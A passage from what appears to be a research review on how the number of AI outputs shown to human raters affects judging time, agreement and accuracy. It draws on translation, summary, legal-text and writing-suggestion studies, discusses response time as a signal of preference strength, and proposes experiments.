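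The 45 seconds spent on the source are divided among n translations, so each added translation reduces the time per translation by less. If nothing else changed, that time would fall from 78 seconds with one translation to 55 with two, 48 with three and 44 with four. The measured times were 54 seconds with three and 59 with four, so something must have made the later translations take longer to judge.

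Comparison is a likely explanation. Raters were asked to score each translation on its own merits, but they seem to have compared them anyway. Scores for translations shown together on one screen differed by 13 to 15 points on average, while scores for translations on different screens differed by 18 to 20. A rater who checks each new translation against all the earlier ones makes one comparison with two translations, three with three, and six with four.

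That explanation fits the totals quite well. If a translator spent 62 seconds on the source, 16 on each translation and 17 on each comparison, the predicted times would match the first three measurements and come to 229 seconds for four translations, close to the 237 measured. But three adjustable numbers can match any three times, so only the fourth time tests the explanation. Translators losing their place among four similar texts could produce the same pattern, and Zouhar and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

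Part of the time saved may also come from people marking fewer errors, rather than from sharing the source. They marked an average of 1.9 errors per translation when they saw one at a time and 1.3 when they saw two, a drop of about a third. The time per translation fell by 29 percent, so the time per marked error hardly changed (40.5 seconds with one translation and 42.2 with two). With three and four translations on the screen, the average number of marked errors rose again, to 1.5 and 1.6.

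Repeated sources could also distort the comparison. Someone who judged one translation at a time saw the same source on 12 different screens, and must have known it well by the end. Someone who judged four at a time saw it on only three screens, so the first reading had more effect on their average time per screen. If the first reading takes 30 seconds longer than later ones, it adds 2.5 seconds to the average screen with one translation, 5 with two, 7.5 with three and 10 with four. This effect grows by the same 2.5 seconds with each extra translation, so it can't explain why later translations add more time than earlier ones. It does suggest that putting several outputs on one screen would save more time in ordinary preference collection, where a rater usually sees each prompt only once.

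### How far the translators' times apply to other raters

The main reason for caution is that the translators had to search every translation for errors and score it, so four were almost certain to take much longer than one. A rater who only has to pick the best of four can stop reading a bad answer after two sentences. That rater's judging time could grow more slowly, but we can't tell from the experiment by how much.

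The number of translators was probably small, too, since the paper shows only six answers to the closing questionnaire. Differences between groups of people can also be larger than differences between formats. In a smaller trial with other translators and only four translation systems, judging one translation at a time took 167 seconds per paragraph, more than twice the 78 seconds in the main experiment. Zouhar and colleagues attribute this to the different people and selection of systems.

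Adding an output can even shorten judging time if it changes the rater's task from scoring to comparing. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight people judge how well captions described images. On average, they chose the better of two captions faster than they scored a single caption from 1 to 5. Minni and colleagues also cite an experiment with paintings in which comparing took 60 percent less time than rating.

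But the choices between captions were rather easy. When people compared captions for different images, the two captions in at least seven of the ten pairs had earlier ratings that differed by 1.9 points or more on the five-point scale. Two answers from the same AI model would usually be closer in quality, so choosing between them might not be faster than scoring one.

Ranking takes longer than choosing between two outputs. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to find an AI-generated magazine cover with the right balance of realism and vivid color. Participants took 2.8 seconds on average to choose between two images and 11.5 seconds to give a full ranking. The number of images and the type of judgment both changed, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

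More surprisingly, people took 16.7 seconds to give a partial ranking, in which they chose some of the images and ordered only those. A partial ranking of a set never has more possible answers than a full one, so if people process information at a fixed rate, it should never take longer. Chen and colleagues suggest that deciding which images to rank was an extra step. The times varied a lot, with standard deviations of 14.0 seconds for partial rankings and 12.3 seconds for full ones, so the gap could be partly due to chance.

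### How much text there is to read

Comparing two long answers can take a rater about 150 times as long as comparing two images. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people compared long AI answers to deliberately difficult questions about news stories, Wikipedia pages, restaurant and business reviews, and research papers. They took 419 seconds on average, about seven minutes, to decide which of two answers was better. Chen's participants took 2.8 seconds to choose between two images. Both decisions had two options, so by Hick's measure each carried at most one bit.

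In a fuller version of the task, people also highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons for each one. This took 455 seconds, only 36 seconds (9 percent) longer than a plain comparison, although they highlighted about ten passages per pair. CH-Wang and colleagues think the extra work added so little time because a plain comparison already requires people to read carefully and work out what they prefer. The difference is less than 4 seconds per passage, so highlighting must have replaced some of the rereading and thinking that people would have done anyway.

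Eye tracking shows roughly how much of a rater's time goes to reading. In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), 24 people read answers to chatbot prompts on a screen while a camera followed their eyes. Volunteers playing the part of an AI assistant had written the answers, which averaged 58 words. Participants saw a prompt, read and rated one answer, did the same with a second, and then chose between the two.

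Participants' eyes stopped on about half of the words, and they spent an average of 0.53 seconds on each of those. That averages 0.26 seconds per word across all the words, or about 230 words a minute. People in de Langis and colleagues' experiment, who had to uncover the text with a mouse, took about a third of a second per word, so using the mouse may have slowed them by roughly a quarter.

At 0.26 seconds per word, the longest source paragraph in the translation experiment would take only 31 seconds to read. But the source would have to take 45 seconds to explain the saving from one translation to two, or 62 seconds according to the calculation with comparisons. Some of the sources were videos, which people can't skim, but the gap is another sign that sharing the source wasn't the only thing that saved time.

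At the same reading speed, the time a rater needs just to read the outputs, before comparing them, grows linearly with their number. The prompts in de Langis and colleagues' experiment averaged 84 words and the responses about 136, so a prompt would take 22 seconds to read and each response 35. Reading everything once would take 93 seconds for two responses, 163 for four and 340 for nine. Going from two to four adds 71 seconds, and going from four to eight adds 141.

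A logarithmic curve through the times for one and two responses predicts 169 seconds for nine. In that time, a rater could read the prompt and about four of the responses. Judging time could therefore follow the curve only if raters left more than half of the text unread.

Raters given many outputs might well not read them all. De Langis and colleagues' raters skipped a good deal of text even with only two responses, and people choosing among 9 to 36 snacks in Thomas and colleagues' experiment looked at a smaller share of the options in larger sets. If a developer found that judging time grew with the logarithm of the number of outputs, the first thing to check would be whether raters were still reading every output.

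For long answers, the total time is substantially longer than the reading time. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators highlighted an average of about 415 words per answer, so the answers were probably at least that long. Reading two answers of 415 words would take about 216 seconds, roughly half of the 419-second total. The rest had to cover the question, any reading of the source document, rereading, and the decision. We can't tell from the total how much time each took.

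### Trying to read preferences from the clock

Some researchers hope to learn how strong a rater's preference is from the time the rater takes to choose. A rater who decides quickly probably has a clear preference, while one who hesitates may find the options nearly equal. The choice alone shows only which option the rater preferred, so a developer could use response time to estimate the strength of that preference without asking another question.

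The usual starting point is an evidence accumulation model for two options. Instead of a separate total for each option, it has a single total that starts at zero, rises with evidence for A and falls with evidence for B. The person picks A when the total reaches a, and B when it reaches −a. On average, the total changes by r per unit of time, where r is the difference in value between the options. The chance of picking A and the mean decision time are

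P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ar))

E(T) = (a/r) tanh(ar)

Here tanh is a standard function that rises from 0 toward 1 when its input is positive. When r is zero, the mean time is a². The first formula is the same one that reward models use, with 2ar as the gap between the scores. The second adds information that choices don't provide, as these values for a = 1 show:

| Difference in value, r | Chance of picking the better option | Mean decision time |
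|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

When r rises from 2 to 3, decision time falls by nearly a third, but the choices hardly change because people almost always pick the better option in both cases. A developer who recorded only choices would need a huge number of them to notice the difference.

If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time equals r/a, which gives the strength of the preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) used this relationship to search for a person's favorite option. In simulations with three sets of real decisions, the search made fewer mistakes than one that used choices alone. Decision times helped most when preferences were strong and added little when they were weak.

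Any error in the estimated decision time carries over into the estimated value. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) designed a training method that is much less sensitive to such errors. A 10 percent error in the estimated times affects the result by something on the order of 1 percent. They tested the method on about 500,000 AI-generated images, but a computer simulated both the choices and the response times from the same accumulation model. The test therefore shows only that the method works if people behave like the model.

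Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, make a stronger case for recording response times. They wanted a model to work out a new person's preferences from a few examples, without retraining. They showed mathematically that a simplified one-layer model can't always do this from choices alone, even with unlimited examples, and that adding response times solves the problem. Their argument also depends on response times reflecting the strength of a preference.

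This is doubtful for text. The recorded time is the decision time plus everything else, such as taking in the options and clicking. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* treats this remainder as the same for every question a given person answers. That is reasonable for pictures of snacks, but for texts, most of the remainder is reading time, which changes with every pair. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder may depend on the text.

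Suppose a rater takes 5 seconds to decide between two equally good answers. According to the table, the decision would take 2.4 seconds if the answers differed in value by 2. An extra 10 words in one of the answers would cancel the time saved, at the reading speed measured with eye tracking.

### When response times failed

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used response times from real judgments of text to train a reward model. The judgments came from MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared AI responses to 5,323 prompts, with four judgments for each comparison. Because response times are noisy, the method assumed only that the faster of two judgments reflected the stronger preference, without converting seconds into a measure of strength. It compared times only within one person's work, because some people are faster than others, and grouped texts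 by length. The reward model learned to score the two responses further apart when the judgment was faster.

In simulations, this method needed 61 to 83 percent as much data to match a reward model trained on choices alone. It performed poorly with the real response times from MultiPref, and Kaufmann and colleagues concluded that response time wasn't a useful sign of preference strength in that dataset.

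The method worked with a better signal, so it was not the problem. When the researchers replaced response time with agreement among the four raters, the reward model scored 3.0 percentage points higher on a separate test than the one trained on choices alone. Using the raters' own statements about whether their preference was slight or clear raised the score by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

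Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the form was too long. MultiPref's raters also said how strong their preference was, compared the responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and gave reasons. The recorded time included all of this. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest trying again with simpler forms.

That may help, but the highlighting experiment suggests that the form isn't the whole problem. A lot of extra marking added only 36 seconds to a seven-minute comparison. That is enough to obscure a difference of 2 or 3 seconds in decision time, but the reading took much longer and could obscure it too. Grouping texts by length only reduces the problem, because two texts of the same length can take very different times to read.

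Reading speed even seems to depend on how good the text is. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that people looked longer at each word of the worse answers, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Earlier raters had labeled the answers as better or worse, so people weren't just lingering over answers they personally disliked. The better answers were also longer, which may have encouraged faster reading. Either way, a researcher can't isolate decision time by multiplying the number of words by an average reading time per word and subtracting the result from the total time, because people are already judging a text while they read it.

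### An experiment that could settle the question

An experimenter could ask raters to pick the best of two, four or eight responses to the same kind of prompt. The responses would have similar lengths in all three conditions, and each rater would see each prompt only once. Raters would not score, highlight or explain anything, because that would add to the time they take to choose.

If judging time is logarithmic, going from four responses to eight will add as much time as going from two to four. If raters read everything once and do little else, it will add twice as much. With 136-word responses, these predictions differ by about 71 seconds. Even if judging times had a standard deviation of 100 seconds, about 95 judgments of each set size would give an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the 5 percent level. A careful experimenter would collect more, because this calculation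 ignores differences between raters, but 95 is far fewer than the 88,000 judgments per set size needed to detect Hick's 0.2 seconds per bit.

The experimenter should also make one response clearly the best, for instance by adding errors to the others, to check that raters don't just choose wrongly more often in larger sets. Eye tracking would show how much of each response they had read.

It is harder to test whether decision time, excluding reading time, grows with the logarithm of the number of responses. The experimenter could show the responses one at a time, as Lopez-Cardona and colleagues did, then show them all together and time the rater's choice. Some raters will have already decided by then and others will start rereading, so the experimenter would have to use the eye tracker to tell them apart. The experimenter could also test the noisy-evidence view by varying how much better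 the best response is than the others.

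## Do raters make more errors when they compare more outputs?

In a simple sense, raters must make more errors when they compare more outputs, because four outputs give them three wrong choices instead of the one they have with two. On the noisy-evidence account, accuracy therefore falls as outputs are added, even if raters judge each one as well as before. Developers need to know whether accuracy falls further because raters forget, skim or lose patience when there is more to compare. There is no consistent sign of this with up to four outputs. For sets of eight or nine long texts, the answer has to be inferred mostly from simpler tasks.

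### Two outputs are already hard to judge

Raters often disagree even about two outputs. When Stiennon and colleagues had raters compare pairs of Reddit summaries, the raters agreed with one another 72 percent of the time and the researchers agreed with one another 73 percent. These figures exclude pairs that either person thought equally good.

Researchers agreed with each other about 65 percent of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80 percent when one came from a model and the other from the person who wrote the post. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed about 95 percent of the time. Much of the disagreement may therefore have come from one person overlooking something or weighing it differently, although some researchers may also have just given way in the discussion.

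People also change their judgments when they repeat a comparison. In the repeat test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people preferred the same response after three days in 51 of 75 comparisons (68 percent). They were more consistent when they had first called a response "much better" (74 percent) than when they had called it "slightly better" (59 percent). With only 75 comparisons, the overall rate could easily be anywhere from 57 to 79 percent.

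Suppose each person has a settled preference and expresses it with probability a each time. The two answers then match with probability a² + (1 − a)², which is 68 percent when a is 80 percent, so one judgment in five would go against the person's preference. This probably overstates the error rate, because the scale had a middle option, and someone who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as inconsistent.

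### Why agreement rates for two and four outputs aren't comparable

Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to pick the best of four outputs. For each of two tasks, two of the paper's authors answered 100 questions that five hired raters had already answered. On Reddit summaries, the two authors agreed with each other 61 percent of the time, and the hired raters agreed with one another 46 percent of the time. On story continuations, where they had to pick the happiest one, the rates were 62 percent for the authors and 38 percent for the hired raters.

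The paper gives conflicting figures for how often hired raters agreed with the authors. The main text reports 38 percent for continuations and 46 percent for summaries. A more detailed table in the appendix reports 44 and 38 percent, and lists the main text's figures as the agreement among hired raters themselves. On either reading, the hired raters did much worse than the authors.

All of these rates are lower than Stiennon and colleagues' 72 percent, but people who choose at random agree half the time with two outputs and only a quarter of the time with four. A simple correction for chance is

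corrected agreement = (observed agreement − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

which is 0 for random choices and 1 for perfect agreement. It puts the researchers' agreement on Reddit summaries at 0.46 with two outputs and 0.48 with four.

The correction removes lucky matches, but larger sets are also more likely to contain a close rival to the best output. To see how much this matters, suppose that two people's impressions of each output are normally distributed and have a correlation of ρ. With two outputs, they make the same choice with probability

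1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

An agreement rate of 73 percent with two outputs corresponds to a ρ of 0.66. With the same ρ, two judges would agree on the best of four outputs about 55 percent of the time, so corrected agreement would fall to 0.40 even though both judged as well as before. The last column of the table uses this model to convert each agreement rate into the rate that equally noisy judges would reach with two outputs.

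| Who judged what | Outputs | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance | Equivalent for two outputs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Researchers, Reddit summaries | 2 | 73% | 0.46 | 73% |
| Researchers, Reddit summaries | 4 | 61% | 0.48 | 77% |
| Hired raters, Reddit summaries | 2 | 72% | 0.44 | 72% |
| Hired raters, Reddit summaries | 4 | 46% | 0.28 | 67% |
| Hired raters, story continuations | 4 | 38% | 0.17 | 61% |

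The researchers look slightly more consistent with four summaries than with two, and the hired raters slightly less. The researchers' raw rates are uncertain by 4 or 5 points, so their difference could be chance. Another likely cause of the hired raters' difference is OpenAI's closer contact with its raters in the later project. The summaries also came from different models. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the number of summaries, but it doesn't suggest a large one. With four summaries, researchers and hired raters differed by 10 points on the equivalent scale, more than either group differed between two and four summaries.

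Some corrections estimate chance agreement from how often people give each answer, and these can mislead when one answer is very common. For *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators per language sorted 100 test questions into two categories. In one case, pairs of annotators agreed 89 percent of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, a common correction of this kind, was only 0.25. From those two numbers, chance agreement works out to about 85 percent, which is the level expected if annotators chose one category about 92 percent of the time. The problem is smaller when outputs are shown in random order, since each position should win about equally often.

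Raters can agree without being accurate, so no correction can turn a measure of agreement into a measure of accuracy. In *Human-powered Sorts and Joins* (2011), online workers ranked pictures of animals by how much each one belongs on Saturn. Their answers agreed more than random answers would have, although the question has no right answer.

### Agreement with one to four translations

The translation experiment by Zouhar and colleagues is a better test, because the same annotators judged one, two, three and four translations on a screen. The researchers measured disagreement as the average difference between two scores for the same translation, on a 0-to-100 scale.

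| Translations shown | Difference between two annotators | Difference between one annotator's two scores | Gap between best and worst system |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 22.4 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 18.7 |
| 4 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 16.5 |

Annotators disagreed with each other least when they compared three translations, and no more when they compared four than when they compared two. This is partly why Zouhar and colleagues recommend three. If more outputs made each judgment noisier, disagreement should have grown steadily with the number of translations.

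However, annotators may have disagreed less when they saw several translations at once partly because they rated the translation systems more alike. The gap between the best and worst systems' average scores was 22.4 points when annotators saw one translation at a time, but only 16.5 to 18.7 points when they saw two, three or four. Disagreement divided by this gap was 0.89 with one translation, 1.09 with two, 0.91 with three and 1.15 with four, so by this measure three were no better than one. Zouhar and colleagues report that individual scores were spread equally widely in every format, which is evidence against this explanation, but the averages matter more for telling systems apart.

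They also checked how stable the ranking of the ten systems was by comparing the ranking from a random part of the data with the ranking from all of it. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.802, 0.786, 0.813 and 0.797 for one, two, three and four translations. A τ of 0.8 means that about 90 percent of the pairs of systems are in the same order. The most and least stable formats differ by less than one pair out of 45.

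A stable ranking can still be wrong. The human translation ranked fifth when annotators saw one translation at a time, but third when they saw three or four. Perhaps its strengths were easier to notice beside machine translations, but without an independent measure of quality we can't tell which ranking is more accurate.

Annotators' agreement with themselves is harder to interpret. They scored some translations twice, and their two scores differed most with two translations on the screen and least with four. Part of the advantage of four may be an artifact, because an annotator who sees identical texts side by side will probably give them identical scores. If the researchers placed the duplicates at random among the 12 translations of a document, both copies would appear on the same screen 9 percent of the time with two per screen, 18 percent with three and 27 percent with four. Without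 those cases, the average difference would rise to about 15.5 points with two per screen, 12.8 with three and 11.5 with four, and annotators would have been most consistent when they judged one translation at a time, with a difference of 9.7 points.

Other features of the task mattered at least as much as the number of translations. In a smaller trial, where annotators always saw one translation at a time, clearer instructions and a scale with labeled steps reduced the difference between annotators from 15.9 to 13.4 points. This reduction was nearly as large as the one from showing three translations instead of one. The same format produced a difference of 20.0 points in the main experiment, which had other annotators and more systems.

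Six annotators stated a maximum set size, and five of them put it below four, the largest they had used. The scores don't show a clear loss of quality at four, so people may find a set uncomfortable before their judgments get worse. The annotators had to mark every error in every translation, and nobody in the experiment had tried sets of five or more.

### What people gain from having something to compare

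Other studies find a clearer benefit in going from one output to two. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, both by scoring them one at a time from 1 to 5 and by choosing the better of two. The researchers turned each expert's choices into a ranking and used Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how closely the experts' rankings agreed. W was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the scores. With five experts per category, these values correspond to average correlations between two experts of about 0.74 and 0.62.

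The experts made far more comparisons than ratings, but Zhao and colleagues found that the rankings from comparisons were still more reliable when they used equal numbers of each. One likely reason is that comparing removes differences in how people use a scale. If one expert gives most paintings a 4 and another gives most a 3, they can still agree about which of two paintings is better.

The benefit is less consistent for translations. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) compared marking errors in one translation with marking them in two side by side. For the two best systems, annotators agreed more in the side-by-side format in both language pairs. For other pairs of systems, the best format depended on the language pair.

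Raters can also reach a different verdict when they compare outputs than when they score each one separately. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected separate scores and direct choices for 500 pairs of AI responses. The preference implied by the scores differed from the direct choice in 58 percent of comparisons, mostly for responses that people considered close in quality. This figure overstates the effect of the format, because different people gave the scores and the choices. A tie in one method and a preference in the other also counted as a disagreement.

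The gain from showing a rater two outputs instead of one doesn't necessarily continue up to eight. A second output gives the rater a reference point. A third may help by showing what else was possible, but each added output is also another text to remember and compare with the rest.

### Squares, faces and larger sets

*Human-powered Sorts and Joins* tested larger sets, with pictures instead of texts. In one experiment, online workers were asked to sort 40 squares by size, in groups of 5, 10 or 20. The smallest square was 20 pixels wide, and each one after it was 3 pixels wider. At least five workers judged every pair, and the researchers used the majority's answer. The resulting order was perfect for groups of 5 and 10. Workers were so reluctant to take on groups of 20, at one cent per task, that the researchers gave up on that size after several hours.

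The order could be perfect even if individual workers made mistakes. If workers independently got each pair right 90 percent of the time, a majority of five would be right 99 percent of the time. Squares are also far easier to compare than texts, because a worker can see all ten at once and check any two with a glance. Still, the result is evidence against a fixed limit of about four or seven items for every kind of comparison.

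In a second experiment in the same paper, workers matched photographs of celebrities and made many more errors with larger sets. Some workers saw one pair at a time and said whether both pictures showed the same person. Others saw two columns of three pictures and clicked on any that matched, which meant checking nine pairs. The average worker found 78 percent of the true matches with single pairs but only 53 percent with the nine-pair grid. With a two-by-two grid, the workers' combined answers were as good as with single pairs.

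The difficulty of looking at six faces explains at most part of the drop. Workers earned one cent per screen however many pairs it held, so they earned a ninth as much per pair with the larger grid. The researchers suspected that bigger tasks attracted people who worked quickly and carelessly. When they gave less weight to unreliable workers, they recovered most of the lost matches. A developer who pays raters per set of AI outputs, whatever its size, could see the same drop.

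Some researchers use sets of four but ask only for the best and worst items, a method called best–worst scaling. These two choices settle the order of five of the six pairs, leaving only the middle two items unordered. *Baby Bear* (2024), which tested ways of collecting ratings on a scale, describes the method as more consistent than scoring items separately, because people compare the items directly. The paper also cites an estimate that it takes about 4.5 times as long as sorting items into categories.

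Leaving out the middle makes sense if that is where people make the most errors. When the quality of nine outputs follows a bell curve, the best is on average about 0.55 standard deviations above the second best, while the fifth is about 0.27 above the sixth. A rater with equally noisy impressions of all nine would therefore confuse adjacent outputs more often in the middle than at either end.

Effort could also fall as the rater works down the list. Someone who has carefully picked the top two of nine may put the rest in order quickly, knowing that nobody will use the seventh-best answer. The Plackett–Luce model assumes the same amount of noise in each successive choice. A researcher can test that assumption by multiplying the scores by a separate factor λₖ at each stage:

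P(i comes next at stage k) = e^(λₖrᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(λₖrⱼ)

If λₖ gets smaller from one stage to the next, the later choices are closer to random. This would matter for training, because 28 of the 36 pairs in a ranking of nine don't include the top output and depend on the order of the rest. A developer who suspects that raters ordered the lower ranks carelessly can keep the first few places and treat the remaining outputs as tied.

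### Trade-offs, memory and neighbors

Ziegler and colleagues blamed much of the disagreement in their four-way choices on trade-offs. One summary might be accurate but leave out the main point, another might cover everything but repeat itself, and a third might contain a small falsehood. Raters could judge each fault separately, but they had to decide which mattered most to choose the best summary. Even Ziegler and colleagues found it hard to do this consistently. They suggested asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary instead, since two people can name different faults and still accept each other's answers.

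*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) supports this explanation with choices between two options, such as lotteries or sums of money paid at different times. People made more errors and chose less consistently when the difference in value was small relative to how dissimilar the options were. In an experiment where the researchers knew each option's exact value, dissimilar options were harder to compare even when the difference in value was the same.

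Similar outputs can be easy to compare. If two answers are identical except that one has a wrong date, a rater who notices the date has an easy choice. Two summaries from the same model are hard to compare because they are often about equally good but differ in many small ways. In a larger set, the rater also has more trade-offs to settle.

On this account, people should find it especially hard to choose among the four responses that Zhang and colleagues showed them, because the researchers had a model write three of them to express different values. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts. Their answers could show how often people agree about the best of four, although many disagreements would reflect real differences in values. To measure the effect of set size, a researcher would also need other people to compare the same responses in pairs.

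Forgetting is probably a bigger problem for text than for pictures. At the reading speed measured with eye tracking, a rater who reads nine responses of 136 words each finishes the first one almost five minutes before the last. Raters can reread if all the texts stay on the screen, and de Langis and colleagues' raters often did so even with only two responses. In the side-by-side translation study, annotators agreed most on the shortest texts, which may be because short texts are easier to remember or because they contain fewer things to disagree about. The longest texts didn't always have the lowest agreement, though.

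The order of the outputs seems to matter little when raters can move freely between them. Zouhar and colleagues found almost no difference between the scores of translations in different positions on the screen. Their annotators could also return to earlier screens and change their answers. Order may affect raters more when they see outputs one after another and can't go back.

The same researchers tested whether a translation's score depends on the other translations shown with it. Each system appeared on many screens with different systems, so they could compare its scores beside strong and weak translations. Appearing with a stronger translation lowered a translation's score by about 0.5 points on average. The largest effect was 1.4 points, for screens of three with a high average score. Appearing with similar translations lowered scores by about 0.2 points, and sometimes raised them.

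Half a point is small compared with the 16 to 22 points between the best and worst systems, and random grouping evens out the effect over many screens. The effect could still change the order of two nearly equal systems if one kept appearing next to stronger translations. It matters less to a developer who only wants to know which output in a set is best, because lowering a weaker output's score doesn't change the winner.

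### Length as a shortcut

A rater with too much to read can save effort by favoring the longest output. *JudgmentBench* directly tests how much length affects people's choices. Lawyers compared pairs of AI-written legal texts of three quality levels and preferred the one intended to be better 66.9 percent of the time. But that text was longer in 99.3 percent of pairs, so someone who always picked the longer text would have chosen the intended text far more often than the lawyers.

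To separate quality from length, the researchers invited 12 of the lawyers back to judge new versions of 300 of their earlier pairs. They kept the better text in each pair and had the model lengthen the weaker one until it was longer than the better one by as much as it had been shorter. A 1,000-word text paired with a better one of 1,400 words, for example, would grow to about 1,800. The share of choices for the text of higher intended quality fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent.

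The researchers estimated the contribution of length with a simple model. If L is the advantage of being longer and Q is the advantage from everything else, then

before the change: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

after the change: 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

This gives 0.133 for L and 0.07 for Q. About two-thirds of the better text's original advantage was therefore associated with its length. If the two texts had been equally long, the lawyers would have preferred the better one only 57 percent of the time. The confidence interval for Q runs from 0.007 to 0.132, so the lawyers may have detected almost none of the other differences in quality, or much more than the estimate implies.

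This doesn't prove that the lawyers were taking a shortcut, because a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions and risks, and the model may have used the extra words to improve the weaker text. In their original choices, the lawyers picked the better text in 64 percent of the pairs with the smallest gaps in length and 66 percent of those with the largest. If they were using length, they seem to have noticed which text was longer but paid little attention to how much longer it was.

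The lawyers' speed suggests that they didn't read everything. They took a median of just under two minutes per comparison, which is enough for about 440 words at the reading speed from the eye-tracking data. In half of the pairs, one text was at least about 600 words longer than the other. The lawyers compared the same three texts in three pairs, so they didn't have to reread everything each time, but three comparisons at that pace allow time for only about 1,300 words. The three texts together were probably at least twice that long.

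Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, found no preference for longer responses. The responses in their study had at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so people could easily read both in full. Raters may use length as a clue mainly when they can't or won't read the whole text, which could explain the difference. This is only a guess, because the two studies also differ in subject, raters and method. If it is right, raters would favor longer outputs more strongly when they compare more of them, since nine medium-sized answers take as much reading as two very long ones.

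Agreement rates wouldn't reveal the problem. Two raters who always choose the longest of nine outputs will agree every time, even when raters who read all nine carefully may disagree about which is best. A developer who moved from pairs to sets of nine could therefore see agreement rise while accuracy fell. The developer could check for this by including some sets in which the longest output is padded with repetition or contains an obvious mistake, and counting how often raters choose it.

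## Does the number of options limit people who review AI work in use?

Paid raters have to judge every output in a set because the developer wants the comparisons. Someone who uses an AI system to write an email or change a program only wants a good result, so they can take the first acceptable draft, combine parts of several, or reject them all. Often they see only one proposal and have to approve or reject it. The number of options can't be the main difficulty in that case, but people still miss a lot.

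### One response or ten

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tested how seeing ten responses from GPT-4 instead of one affects people. Each of the 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, got one question, such as who invented the lightbulb or how to keep a healthy work-life balance. They answered it under three conditions, with the help of one response, ten responses, or ten responses in which similar passages had the same color. They had up to two minutes to read one response and four to read ten. After each condition, they filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task feels.

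Participants didn't report a significantly higher workload with ten responses than with one. Swoopes and colleagues argue that the load can't be the same for someone who truly engages with all ten, so participants may not have read them thoroughly. They also suggest that the study was too small to detect the difference, or that the responses were too similar to be demanding.

Time probably wasn't the obstacle. The paper includes ten responses to a logic puzzle that total nearly 500 words, which would take about two minutes to read at the speed measured with eye tracking.

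Several participants checked whether the ten responses were consistent, and trusted the model more when they were. This check can mislead people on the puzzle. Keira and Clarissa both have brothers, but Keira is the oldest in her family and Clarissa is the youngest in hers, so Clarissa is the one with an elder brother. Eight of the ten responses begin by naming Keira. Four contain the right answer somewhere, but a person who skimmed the opening sentences and chose the majority answer would be wrong.

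People tend to follow the majority. In *One vs. Many*, Lee et al. (2024) had 252 people read one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages gave the right answer and others a wrong one. Among people who had answered correctly beforehand, 18 of 19 changed to the wrong answer when every passage they saw was wrong, and 11 of 16 did when two of the three were wrong. Two conflicting passages improved comprehension, but three had no significant effect. A reader has to work out which of two conflicting passages is right, while a third provides a majority.

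### More suggestions for writers and programmers

*The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition* is the most direct test of how the number of suggestions affects people at work. In this 2021 experiment, 156 people each wrote four short emails, with zero, one, three or six suggested phrases of up to four words appearing as they typed.

| Phrases shown | Seconds to pick one | Share of lists from which people took a phrase | Seconds per email |
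|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | – | – | 196 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 10% | 188 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 15% | 209 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 19% | 247 |

A logarithmic curve through the first two selection times predicts 5.1 seconds for six phrases, and a straight line predicts 6.5 seconds. The measured time is closer to the logarithmic curve. But each bit of information added 1 to 1.5 seconds, at least five times as much as in Hick's task.

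However, people may not have read the whole list. Six four-word phrases would take about 6 seconds to read at the eye-tracking speed, which is longer than people took to read and choose. When shown six phrases, they picked the top one 5.8 percent of the time and each of the bottom two 1.6 percent. They may have stopped reading partway down, or the better phrases may have tended to come first.

Extra phrases also raised the acceptance rate less than one might expect. If each phrase had an independent 10 percent chance of suiting the writer, a list of six would contain a suitable one 47 percent of the time, but people accepted a phrase from only 19 percent of six-phrase lists.

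People took 59 seconds more to write an email when they were offered six phrases at a time than when they were offered one, although the emails weren't any longer. They accepted about eight phrases per email on average, so taking longer to choose each one explains less than half of the difference. They probably spent much of the remaining extra time looking at lists that they then ignored. People offered one phrase took 8 seconds less than when they were offered none, but that difference wasn't significant.

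Writers still often like having a choice. In *Choice Over Control*, Dang, Goller and colleagues (2023) let 129 people request either one or three suggestions while writing short texts. Participants accepted a suggestion in 55 percent of requests for one and 74 percent of requests for three, and 75 people said they preferred several suggestions, while 23 preferred one. Writing time was almost identical, but the researchers had asked everyone to write for five minutes, so the experiment was unlikely to show a difference.

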